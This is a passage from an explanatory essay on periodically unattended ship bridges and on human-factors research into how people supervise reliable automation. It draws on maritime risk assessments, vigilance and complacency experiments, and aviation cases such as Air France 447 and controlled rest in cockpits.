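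Finland's ECAMARIS project took the idea further. Tervo chaired its steering committee, so the project was not independent of ABB. *Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* (Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 11 participants, three of them from industry. The participants agreed that safety was the main reason to develop such a bridge, and that the system must recognise its own limits early enough to call the crew in time. According to ABB, interviews with seafarers led the project to add reports on the system's health and a warning when it neared those limits. This work helps define what to build, but it does not show whether anyone would be less tired.

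*Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges* (Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first experiments, in which eight experienced navigators went through four scenarios in a bridge simulator, with the bridge either continuously manned or periodically unattended. Performance, workload and situation awareness were broadly similar, though navigators may have been better at foreseeing what would happen next when the bridge was periodically unattended. They worried about detecting failures and quickly grasping the situation after an alarm. With eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The similar workload is reassuring, but the case for B0 rests on sleep, which these scenarios did not test.

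Nobody has measured how officers sleep while a merchant ship crosses an ocean with its bridge unattended, because STCW does not allow the bridge to be left. MARIN planned to start its project in spring 2026, with ABB, Lloyd's Register and several shipping companies among its prospective partners. It intends to estimate how many watch hours an unattended bridge would save on different routes, test alarms in simulators and obtain approval for a trial. That estimate will be useful, but a trial would also have to record sleep.

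### B ZERO and its risk assessment

Germany's B ZERO project aims to leave the bridge unattended for up to eight hours, enough for a full night's sleep. The research centre Fraunhofer CML leads the government-funded project, whose partners include the shipowner Bernhard Schulte. B ZERO automates more than ABB's 2018 proposal, which concentrates on monitoring and calling the officer. One module detects other ships, another works out how to avoid them, and a controller carries out the manoeuvre. The system calls the officer when it cannot handle a situation.

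In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) estimated whether leaving the bridge periodically unattended would be as safe as a conventional watch. They identified 27 hazardous conditions and drew 63 fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) when either cause is enough and p × q when both are necessary. They then used the failure probabilities in event trees, which work forwards from a blackout or engine breakdown to a possible collision, or from dangerous weather to a possible sinking.

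An unattended bridge can be safer because an accident requires two failures, while on a conventional bridge it may require only the officer to fail. The researchers estimate a 2.6% probability that the collision-avoidance software fails and a 4.8% probability that the switch to human control fails. If these failures are independent, both happen about once in 800 times.

| | Unattended bridge | Conventional bridge |
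|---|---|---|
| Collision, blackout (per 10 million) | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Collision, machinery failure (per 10 million) | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Collision, total (per 10 million) | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Foundering, total (per 10,000) | 7.6 | 79.6 |

Yildiz and colleagues describe the risks on an unattended bridge as generally an order of magnitude lower than on a conventional one, which is true of foundering, but total collision risk is only about 41% lower. After a blackout, a collision is about three times as likely as on a conventional bridge, because the system that should call the crew has also lost power.

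These figures depend heavily on their inputs. The software's failure rates came from early tests and expert opinion, and many of the others came from older literature. The researchers took the event trees for the conventional bridge from a 2015 master's thesis. They also assumed that owners would install and maintain all the safety equipment properly, and that accidents would be no more severe than today.

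The most doubtful assumption is independence. Traffic that the software cannot handle is likely to be difficult for a person too, and that person may have been asleep a few minutes earlier. Failure of the switch to human control was already the most likely hazard, at about one in 21, and the B ZERO component that most affected the result. If being woken makes that failure even more likely, the advantage in collisions shrinks. However, the comparison leaves out the main benefit that supporters expect, which is that officers will be better rested on their later watches. In a follow-up, *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition*, Yildiz, Burmeister and Constapel (2025) recommend concentrating safeguards on failures that are both likely and connected to many others.

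### The engine room went first

On many ships, engineers handed their night watches to machines decades ago. They used to stand watches around the clock, typically four hours on and eight off. Once sensors and alarms could monitor the machinery, these ships left the engine room unattended at night. The engineers moved to day work, roughly 0800 to 1700, with one on call each night.

The National Academies call this a clear success. One American operator reported that its average engine department had shrunk from eight people to five, and the average working day from 11.5 hours to 10.5. The five worked and ate together, and the company said they all got a full, uninterrupted night's sleep, though for the engineer on call that can be true only on nights without an alarm. Deck officers, who had shared the old watch pattern with the engineers, felt increasingly alienated.

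A night alarm takes away more sleep than the time spent dealing with it. If an engineer spends 20 minutes on a fault and then needs the 45 minutes that Horizon allowed for winding down and falling asleep, one alarm takes away over an hour of sleep. Expecting an alarm may also make sleep lighter, even if none comes. The operator's figures cover working hours, so they don't show how much sleep the on-call engineer lost. A deck officer might lose more, because on a ship with two watchkeepers each would be on call every other night.

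The jobs also differ. An engineer answers an alarm about machinery whose layout never changes, while an officer called to the bridge after hours away has to work out, in the dark, where several ships are going.

Engineers also lost some of their feel for the machinery. In *Smarter Ships*, Morgan (2026), a former marine engineer who trained in the late 1970s, recalls learning on watch to notice a change in a pump's vibration, the smell of overheating insulation or a different note in the exhaust. Engineers now wait for an alarm, and may miss a slow fault that stays within the sensors' limits. Morgan adds that engineers on highly automated ships can face dozens of alarms in one watch and start to tune them out. This is one engineer's opinion, but something similar applies on the bridge, where an officer who has watched the traffic build for two hours knows things about it that are hard to learn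 from a screen in five minutes.

### Who gets the freed hours?

Owners might use the time that automation saves to cut the crew or give the officers more paperwork. In the engine-room figures, for example, if all eight people worked the old average day, the department did 92 hours of work a day, and the five who remained did 52.5. Cutting three jobs accounted for 34.5 of the 39.5 hours saved, and the remaining five people each worked one hour less a day.

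ABB says smaller crews were among the benefits that ECAMARIS set out to study. *Development of Labor Saving Support System Based on Ship Onboard Operation Modeling*, by Numano and colleagues, describes a later Japanese system that is meant to save labour by talking to a lone officer and taking on part of the look-out. Even if no jobs are cut, officers may not spend the time saved resting. Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO* promises officers both relief and more room for other tasks. The company says tight schedules leave little time for either rest or administration, so the two will compete for any hours that B ZERO frees. Participants in the ECAMARIS workshop feared that a system designed without attention to ergonomics might not reduce the crew's workload at all.

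One supporter, Douglas Owen, the human-factors consultant who worked on ECAMARIS, argues that the technology should strengthen the existing crew instead of replacing it. That is a sensible aim, but he does not decide how many people a ship carries. Other supporters point to a shortage of seafarers and argue that if owners cannot fill posts, automation relieves the people who would otherwise have to cover them. Koskinen and colleagues record this argument and the reply that skilled seafarers are available in countries with lower wages.

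Maintenance may limit how far crews can be cut. Eriksen's thesis *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* found that large ships need a great deal of maintenance and that automating navigation would hardly change this. Officers freed from the bridge are obvious candidates to do that work.

The best counterargument also comes from the engine room, where the engineers who stayed worked shorter days and no longer stood night watches. A smaller crew can be better rested if enough of the work disappears. The National Academies therefore recommended that the authorities check how the remaining work is shared before approving a smaller crew. For an unattended bridge, that would mean checking the officers' actual sleep as well as their rest records, which crews often falsify.

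Even if officers got every freed hour, most of the relief would go to ships that need it less. B0 needs 96 miles of clear water ahead, which is common in mid-ocean but almost never available on short coastal routes. Ocean-going ships are also more likely to have three watchkeepers. The *Kairit*, crossing the southern Baltic, could not have met the conditions on the night its chief officer fell asleep, and neither could the *Danio* off north-east England. Lehtovaara and Tervo could fairly reply that officers who rest in mid-ocean will reach the coast fresher, but this doesn't help officers who work only on coastal routes. Lennart Swoboda, who heads Bernhard Schulte's work on autonomy, acknowledges that crews most need relief in dense traffic, where B ZERO is not yet designed to work.

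## Why do people monitor reliable automation badly?

With HiNAS Control and similar systems, an officer spends much of the watch looking for mistakes that rarely happen. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, mostly with volunteers in laboratories. They have found that people's attention fades with time and that people with other things to do neglect equipment that seems to be working. Even someone who is watching may not understand the system's actions well enough to take over.

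### Mackworth's clock

The research began with radar operators in the Second World War. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth saw them get worse at detecting targets over long periods of watching. He then built a test in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. Over a two-hour session, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

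Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 historical review, Mackworth found it with sounds as well as sights. A telephone call during the session temporarily restored performance.

An ordinary watch is full of such interruptions, as the officer takes bearings, answers the radio and talks to the look-out. Each automated task makes the watch a little more like Mackworth's test. Signals may also be much rarer on a ship. Mackworth's pointer jumped several times every half hour, while a good navigation system may run for months without a serious error.

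People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or less willing to report doubtful signals. Signal detection theory separates these causes. If H is the proportion of signals that someone reports, and F is the proportion of non-signals that they report by mistake, then their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

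Suppose an observer starts with H = 84% and F = 16%, so that d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later H is 69% and F is 7%, and d′ = 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2. This observer can tell signals from noise as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them. If F had stayed at 16%, d′ would have fallen to 1.5, which is a real loss of sensitivity.

When real signals are rare, people can reasonably hesitate to act on a doubtful one, because most doubtful signals will be false. An officer whose radar alarm has sounded 50 times for harmless traffic has some reason to doubt it the next time.

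### Too little to do, or too much?

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. According to overload theories, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than a person can restore them. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that people start doing it mindlessly and think about other things.

*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024) explains that researchers can test these theories by changing how demanding the task is. Performance should fall faster on a harder task if overload is the cause, and on an easier task if underload is the cause.

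There is evidence for both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites experiments in which harder tasks produced a larger decrement. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes one where accuracy fell more when people had to remember where things were, which is also part of keeping track of traffic. On the other side, people who describe themselves as more mindless are worse at spotting rare targets. In the 2024 experiment, a weak electric current applied to the scalp reduced the decrement only when the task was demanding. That would make sense if hard and dull tasks wear people down in different ways.

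A ship's officer can face both kinds of task on the same voyage. In dense traffic, supervising the automation means comparing its plan with the movements of many ships, while in mid-ocean there is almost nothing to compare. Lost sleep seems to make the effect of demanding tasks worse, according to the 2025 review. The officers who most need automation to relieve their fatigue may therefore be the least fit to supervise it.

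### Bainbridge's argument

The vigilance decrement is only part of the problem, because a supervisor must also be able to do something about a failure. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, but most of the argument applies to a ship's bridge:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must now monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong.
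2. Taking over requires practised skills, which fade when people don't use them. The operator also needs them most at a moment when something has already failed and the job is harder than usual.
3. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what was happening. A supervisor who has to act at once must do so with very little information.
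4. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Alarms must therefore do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.
5. The owner installed the computer because it decides better than a person, so a person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not have the knowledge to do that.
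6. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring for rare failures is "humanly impossible" is too strong, given Mackworth's results. His volunteers' accuracy fell by about a tenth in the first half hour and then more slowly, so they were still detecting most signals after two hours. Failures at sea may be so much rarer than Mackworth's signals, though, that performance there would be worse.

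The fifth step is also weaker on a ship than in a fast industrial process. A competent officer can often tell, without repeating the software's calculations, whether a proposed course will clear the other ships, and usually has a few minutes to do so. This may not be true in a crowded strait, where the software has to account for a dozen ships at once.

The second and third steps are better supported. ABB implicitly accepts the third in its proposal for an unattended bridge, which gives a returning officer time to assess the situation. As for skill, Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, and she doubted that later generations would have the same ability. Today's officers learned to avoid collisions themselves, so trials with them may overestimate how well officers will perform if they learn the job while a machine avoids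 collisions for them.

Bainbridge also pointed out that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot might counter a steering problem with more and more rudder, so the heading stays steady until the rudder reaches its limit. Making the operator keep a log is a weak safeguard, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Thorough checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

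### Complacency and bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliance on automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

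For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what the routine had missed. Constant reliability seems to have encouraged them to stop looking, while the changes kept the others checking.

In a second experiment, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this setting therefore depended on other work competing for attention. Owners who fill the time saved on the bridge with paperwork, like the reports that occupied the second mate of the *Hafnia Nile*, risk encouraging complacency.

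An officer with no other work would not necessarily monitor well. The sessions lasted half an hour and contained repeated malfunctions, so they are weak evidence about a four-hour watch on which nothing fails. Extra tasks may keep an officer awake but also draw attention away from the automation, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would matter more at 0400.

In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the two overlap because both depend on how people direct their attention. Complacency leads people to check too little. Bias can then lead an officer to make an error of omission, such as missing a fishing boat because no alarm sounded, or an error of commission, such as following the software's wrong advice to turn towards shallow water.

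Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. They reported that simple practice did not remove complacency and that instructions did not prevent bias, so telling officers to be more vigilant is unlikely to be enough. An officer can also look directly at a radar echo without taking in what it means.

### Out of the loop

People who leave decisions to a machine may also stop understanding the situation, which human-factors researchers call being "out of the loop". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave participants an expert system to help with navigation decisions in a driving task, and then took it away. Participants had poorer situation awareness when the system had made the decisions for them, and they were slower to decide once it was gone. Their understanding of what the information meant suffered most, and intermediate levels of automation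 did less harm.

Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) looked for similar problems at sea in *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*. Dynamic positioning automatically controls a vessel's propellers and thrusters to hold it in place, for example beside an oil platform. The researchers interviewed 13 experienced operators about 24 incidents in which dynamic positioning had nearly gone badly wrong. In 19 of the incidents, the operator did not expect the incident before it began to escalate. In 14, the operator learned what triggered it only after it was over.

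All 24 operators' accounts nevertheless ended with the operator preventing an accident. In nine cases, the operator realised something was wrong without identifying the cause, so people can evidently recover from a failure they only partly understand. But the researchers chose incidents with successful recoveries, so the interviews cannot show how often operators fail. The interviews also relied on what people remembered.

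*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Losing awareness is therefore a reason for concern, but a low score on an awareness test does not by itself show that someone will handle a failure badly.

### Better routine work, worse failures

The more a task is automated, the better normal work might go and the harder failures might be to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

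They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
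| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance. The evidence on failures is thinner and more mixed, since only five of the nine experiments found that more automation worsened performance when the automation failed. The workload result was also weak, and two experiments found that automation increased workload.

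The trade-off looked strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. On a ship, that is roughly the step from calculating a closest point of approach to proposing a new course. Six experiments included this step, but only two of them measured performance after a failure. The average tau for those two was −0.90, a result that needs more support before anyone uses it to design a ship's bridge.

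Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and ship's officers might do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full simulator of their control room. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. They handled failures no worse, and their workload did not fall. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned in 2018 whether the meta-analysis's ranking method could support its conclusions.

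Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that helped crews carry out procedures kept working, so one would expect it to help them deal with the failure. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, which a trained operator might know without knowing the current readings. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

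These are good objections, especially the one about the valve, but they leave the meta-analysis with little evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to complex, real work is an open question.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition of failure behind the valve objection. On a ship, navigation software can work as its makers intended and still steer towards danger if a sensor gives it a false position. An officer has to deal with that whether or not researchers count it as an automation failure. Experiments in which an aid stops working may be a poor guide to how well officers would notice this kind of error.

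The trade-off may also depend on design. Wickens argued in a presentation for NASA that operators could handle failures better, without losing the benefits of automation, if the design made it easier to see how the system worked.

### How often should an officer check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to research on complacency. Researchers had called people complacent without establishing how often they should have checked the automation. Checking a system takes attention away from other things, so it may be sensible to check rarely if the system rarely fails. Someone who does this will miss some failures, but that does not prove that they checked too little. To show complacency, researchers need to establish how often people should check and show that they checked less than that.

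Suppose failures happen at random and an officer checks at regular intervals. A failure is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. If the officer checks every 12 minutes, the average delay is 6 minutes, during which a ship at 15 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. With checks every 30 minutes, the average delay is 15 minutes and the ship travels 3.75 nautical miles.

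A ship that goes five degrees off course at that speed will be about a third of a mile from its track after 15 minutes. This hardly matters in mid-ocean but could put the ship aground in a narrow channel.

The best interval balances the cost of checking against the cost of delay. Let each check cost c, let failures occur λ times a minute, and let each minute of unnoticed failure cost k. If the officer checks every T minutes, the average cost per minute is c/T + λkT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). If 12 minutes is right for a system that fails once in 1,000 hours, the interval changes as follows:

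| Average time between failures | Harm per minute of delay | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Same as now | 12 min |
| 4,000 hours | Same as now | 24 min |
| 1,000 hours | Four times as much | 6 min |
| 4,000 hours | Four times as much | 12 min |

Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that better automation can justify fewer checks. But the interval between checks grows only with the square root of reliability, so a system that fails a quarter as often justifies half as many checks. If harm also follows a failure four times as fast, the officer should check as often as before.

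This formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a collision or grounding happens all at once when the ship runs out of room. Suppose an officer can leave a failure unnoticed for ten minutes and still have time to understand it and turn the ship. Checking every ten minutes then catches every failure in time. If the officer checks every T minutes, where T is more than ten, the share of failures caught too late is 1 − 10/T, which is one in six at 12 minutes and two in three at 30. With one failure per 1,000 hours, the officer would be too late once in 6,000 hours when checking every 12 minutes and once in 1,500 hours when checking every 30.

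With a fixed deadline like this, the best policy is either to check every ten minutes or not to check at all. A failure begins in about one ten-minute period out of 6,000, so checking is worthwhile if an accident would be worse than the burden of 6,000 checks, as a grounding plainly would be. It would make sense for the officer to stop checking only if failures were extremely rare or a dependable alarm could catch them.

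Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which measured how well people detected failures without establishing how often they should have looked. But people sensibly checking less because failures are rare cannot easily explain the whole result, because the constant-reliability condition included an automated routine that was consistently unreliable. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed later experiments that set a standard by comparing the information people looked at with what they needed to verify an automated diagnosis. Some people checked less than they needed to.

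An officer also cannot easily work out the right interval from experience. After n hours without a failure, the officer can be 95% confident only that failures occur less often than about 3/n times an hour. For example, 300 hours without a failure, which is more than five weeks of eight-hour days on watch, rule out only rates above one failure in 100 hours. A system that fails on average once in 200 hours has about a 22% chance of running that long without a failure.

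Failures at sea are unlikely to be random. Poor visibility, radar clutter and dense traffic can all make navigation harder for the software, and dense traffic also gives the officer less time to recover. It would make sense for the officer to check the automation rarely on the open ocean and often near the coast. But the officer would have to notice when conditions change, and may be relying on the automation for that too.

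## What happened when cockpits were automated?

Unlike most volunteers in laboratory experiments, airline pilots are professionals who have supervised automation for decades, and investigators examine their accidents in detail. Flying became much safer as machines took over more of it. It should have become more dangerous if people were as bad at supervising automation as Bainbridge feared.

### How much credit does automation deserve?

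Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jet airliners into four generations by the technology in their cockpits.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
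| 4 | 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do | 0.04 |

Each rate is a ten-year average. The first ends in 1981, the second in about 2008 and the other two in 2025, so differences between these periods reflect everything else that improved in the meantime as well as changes in cockpits. Airbus also credits regulation, safety culture and better training, including the teamwork training that became standard for crews in the 1980s.

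Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, because both were flying in the same decade. The newer aircraft had less than a third of the older ones' fatal accident rate. But the fourth generation's rate is based on fewer than ten fatal accidents in a decade, since these aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years. The rate also excludes the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights.

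The types of accident are more informative. Crashes in which pilots flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or sea fell by 87% between the second and third generations. Airbus attributes this to the new displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings. The comparison isn't clean, because US airlines had to fit an early form of terrain warning from the mid-1970s, when most of their aircraft belonged to the older generations. Crashes after a loss of control fell by 91% between the third and fourth generations, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* records no fatal ones in the newest generation in the past ten years. Airbus attributes this fall to flight envelope protection, which, for example, stops a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings no longer provide enough lift. Better engines cannot explain much of either fall, because Airbus counts accidents caused mainly by equipment failure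 separately.

Terrain warnings and envelope protection catch the mistakes of a pilot who is flying, whereas an autopilot or navigation computer flies the aircraft while the pilot watches for its mistakes. The accident figures are good evidence for the safety devices, but they cannot show how much the autopilot improved or reduced safety. At sea, an ECDIS depth alarm resembles a terrain warning, while HiNAS Control is closer to an autopilot.

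### Less work in cruise, more near the airport

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then one of the most automated airliners. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. Automation tended to reduce work in cruise, when they had little to do anyway, and to add work near airports, when they were busiest. If a controller changed the route or runway, for example, a pilot might have to reprogram the computer during the descent.

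Wiener adds in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that crews spent less time looking out of the window near airports. The new cockpits required less physical work but more planning and monitoring, and many pilots worried about becoming complacent. These are pilots' opinions rather than measurements of workload, but they persisted. Hutchins (1999) asked pilots some of the same questions about ten years later and found them even more positive about automation overall, but more likely to see programming as a distraction from flying. Hutchins thought heavier air traffic or a difference in airline policy might explain the change.

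Navigation software could likewise ease the work of a ship's officer mostly on watches that were already quiet, if it runs itself in mid-ocean but needs new instructions and closer checking in a crowded strait.

### Where pilots' thoughts go

Pilots who have less to do could use the time to think ahead. To test whether they do, Casner and Schooler (*Thoughts in Flight*, 2014) had 18 airline pilots fly an approach to New York in a Boeing 747 simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

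Pilots planned ahead or thought about the wider flight 56% of the time with the higher of two levels of automation, compared with 29% at the lower level. This supports the case for automation. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels, at 18% and 21%, and depended much more on whether the pilots had something to do. The pilot under test had unrelated thoughts 2% of the time when one of the pilots was entering instructions into the automation, and 25% of the time when nobody was.

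The pilots chose the level of automation and used the lower one for only 24 of the 144 answers, so the comparison between levels is rough. Casner and Schooler also point out that a short, demanding approach under observation probably produces less daydreaming than a long cruise. In a later experiment that UC Santa Barbara describes, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time and missed a quarter of what they were supposed to monitor. Other tasks, such as talking to controllers, kept them from getting tired but also made them miss things, which suggests that giving a watchkeeper extra work to stay alert could have the same drawback.

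### Which skills fade?

AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 80% of 151 respondents to a European survey said manual and mental flying skills decline without practice. Simulator tests suggest that the mental skills are the bigger worry. Sixteen experienced 747 pilots flew with various parts of the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, although few practised without any aids. But when they had to navigate without the computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach.

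The experimenters also gave the pilots faulty instruments and disabled the warnings. When the altimeter was wrong, all 16 noticed a problem, but five did not check the reading against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 came close to stalling.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following what the computer is doing may help preserve navigation skill. But the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost through automation. For a ship's officer, the skill that lasted corresponds to steering, while those that faded correspond to keeping track of the ship's position and noticing that a sensor is wrong, which a supervisor needs most.

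### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, with two co-pilots at the controls, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilots had to fly by hand. Envelope protection, which also needs reliable airspeed readings, no longer prevented a stall.

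One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Other crews had met the same fault and kept control, so the handover did not make a crash inevitable. But it came without warning, at night, and the fault that shut off the automation also made it hard for people to understand what the aircraft was doing. This accident shows how software and the switch to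 human control might fail together, contrary to what the B ZERO risk assessment assumed.

### Northwest 188

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 from San Diego to Minneapolis flew more than 100 miles past its destination at cruising altitude. The autopilot was working properly. The two pilots had taken out their laptops to discuss the airline's new scheduling system, and for over an hour they did not respond to air traffic controllers. They realised where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. They turned back and landed safely.

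The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the incident happened because the pilots failed to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight. Both pilots said they had been awake, so rest would not necessarily have prevented it. Having a second qualified pilot in the cockpit did not help either, because the same conversation distracted both.

### Naps in the cockpit

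Researchers have also tested planned rest in the cockpit as a direct remedy for tiredness. For a NASA study published in 1994, Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues observed 21 volunteers from three-person 747 crews on four consecutive scheduled flights across the Pacific, in the middle of each crew's trip. Twelve had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats during cruise, taking turns so that two people were always on duty. The other nine worked as usual, with no planned rest.

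Those allowed to rest fell asleep on 93% of occasions, taking about six minutes on average and sleeping for about 26. Afterwards, they did better than the others on a reaction test. The researchers also used recordings of brain activity and eye movements to count brief signs of sleepiness in the last 90 minutes of flight. They found 34 among the twelve who had rested and 120 among the nine who had not. In the last half hour, which included the descent and landing, the rested group had none and the other group had 22.

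This is better evidence about automation and rest than anything from ships, because the researchers measured real crews at work and compared them with a group that did not nap. But the groups were small, and everyone knew who was napping. The naps helped the pilots stay alert for the landing but did not remove most of their sleep debt. A ship's officer might benefit from a nap before reaching busy waters, but would still need longer sleep to recover from weeks of six hours on, six hours off.

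European airlines now use a version of this called controlled rest. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes guidance that lets one pilot rest for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The rested pilot must then wait 20 minutes before taking control, to overcome sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and must also get a briefing. Cabin crew stay in frequent contact with the flying pilot in case that pilot falls asleep too.

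### One pilot flying, one asleep

On long flights, airlines usually carry one or two extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed carrying only two pilots, with one sleeping while the other flies alone in cruise. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to examine flying with smaller crews. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on reduced crews for long-haul flights, which the two companies hoped to introduce by 2025.

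The proposal resembles the periodically unattended bridge, except that someone would always be in the cockpit. One pilot could leave to rest only if the autopilot was on, there were no serious failures, and no bad weather or other trouble was expected. After the pilots briefed each other, the resting pilot could be away for up to two and a half hours, including time to wake up and be briefed again. If the conditions no longer held, the pilot flying would wake the other.

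EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Rutten and colleagues reviewed earlier research, conducted interviews, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then assessed whether a lone pilot could manage each flight task and emergency as safely as two.

In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone and the other rested, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Their workload was comfortable, and they reported being bored throughout. This is consistent with passive fatigue, though the experiment does not separate the effects of monotony and lost sleep. The resting pilot would get more chances to sleep than today's two-pilot crews do, but Rutten and colleagues could not say whether pilots would be less tired overall.

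Returning to work after a rest was also difficult. Earlier research suggested that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in the second experiment found it hard to stay out of the work for a fixed recovery period, especially if the captain had just woken. Crews also said they had trouble working as a team again. They handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flight, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment therefore did not test the harder case of a pilot woken by the fire.

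A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. One participant, dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. If the lone pilot fell ill, the aircraft would have to detect it. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took an average of a minute and a half to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to find a pilot who had collapsed, and might miss less obvious signs. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

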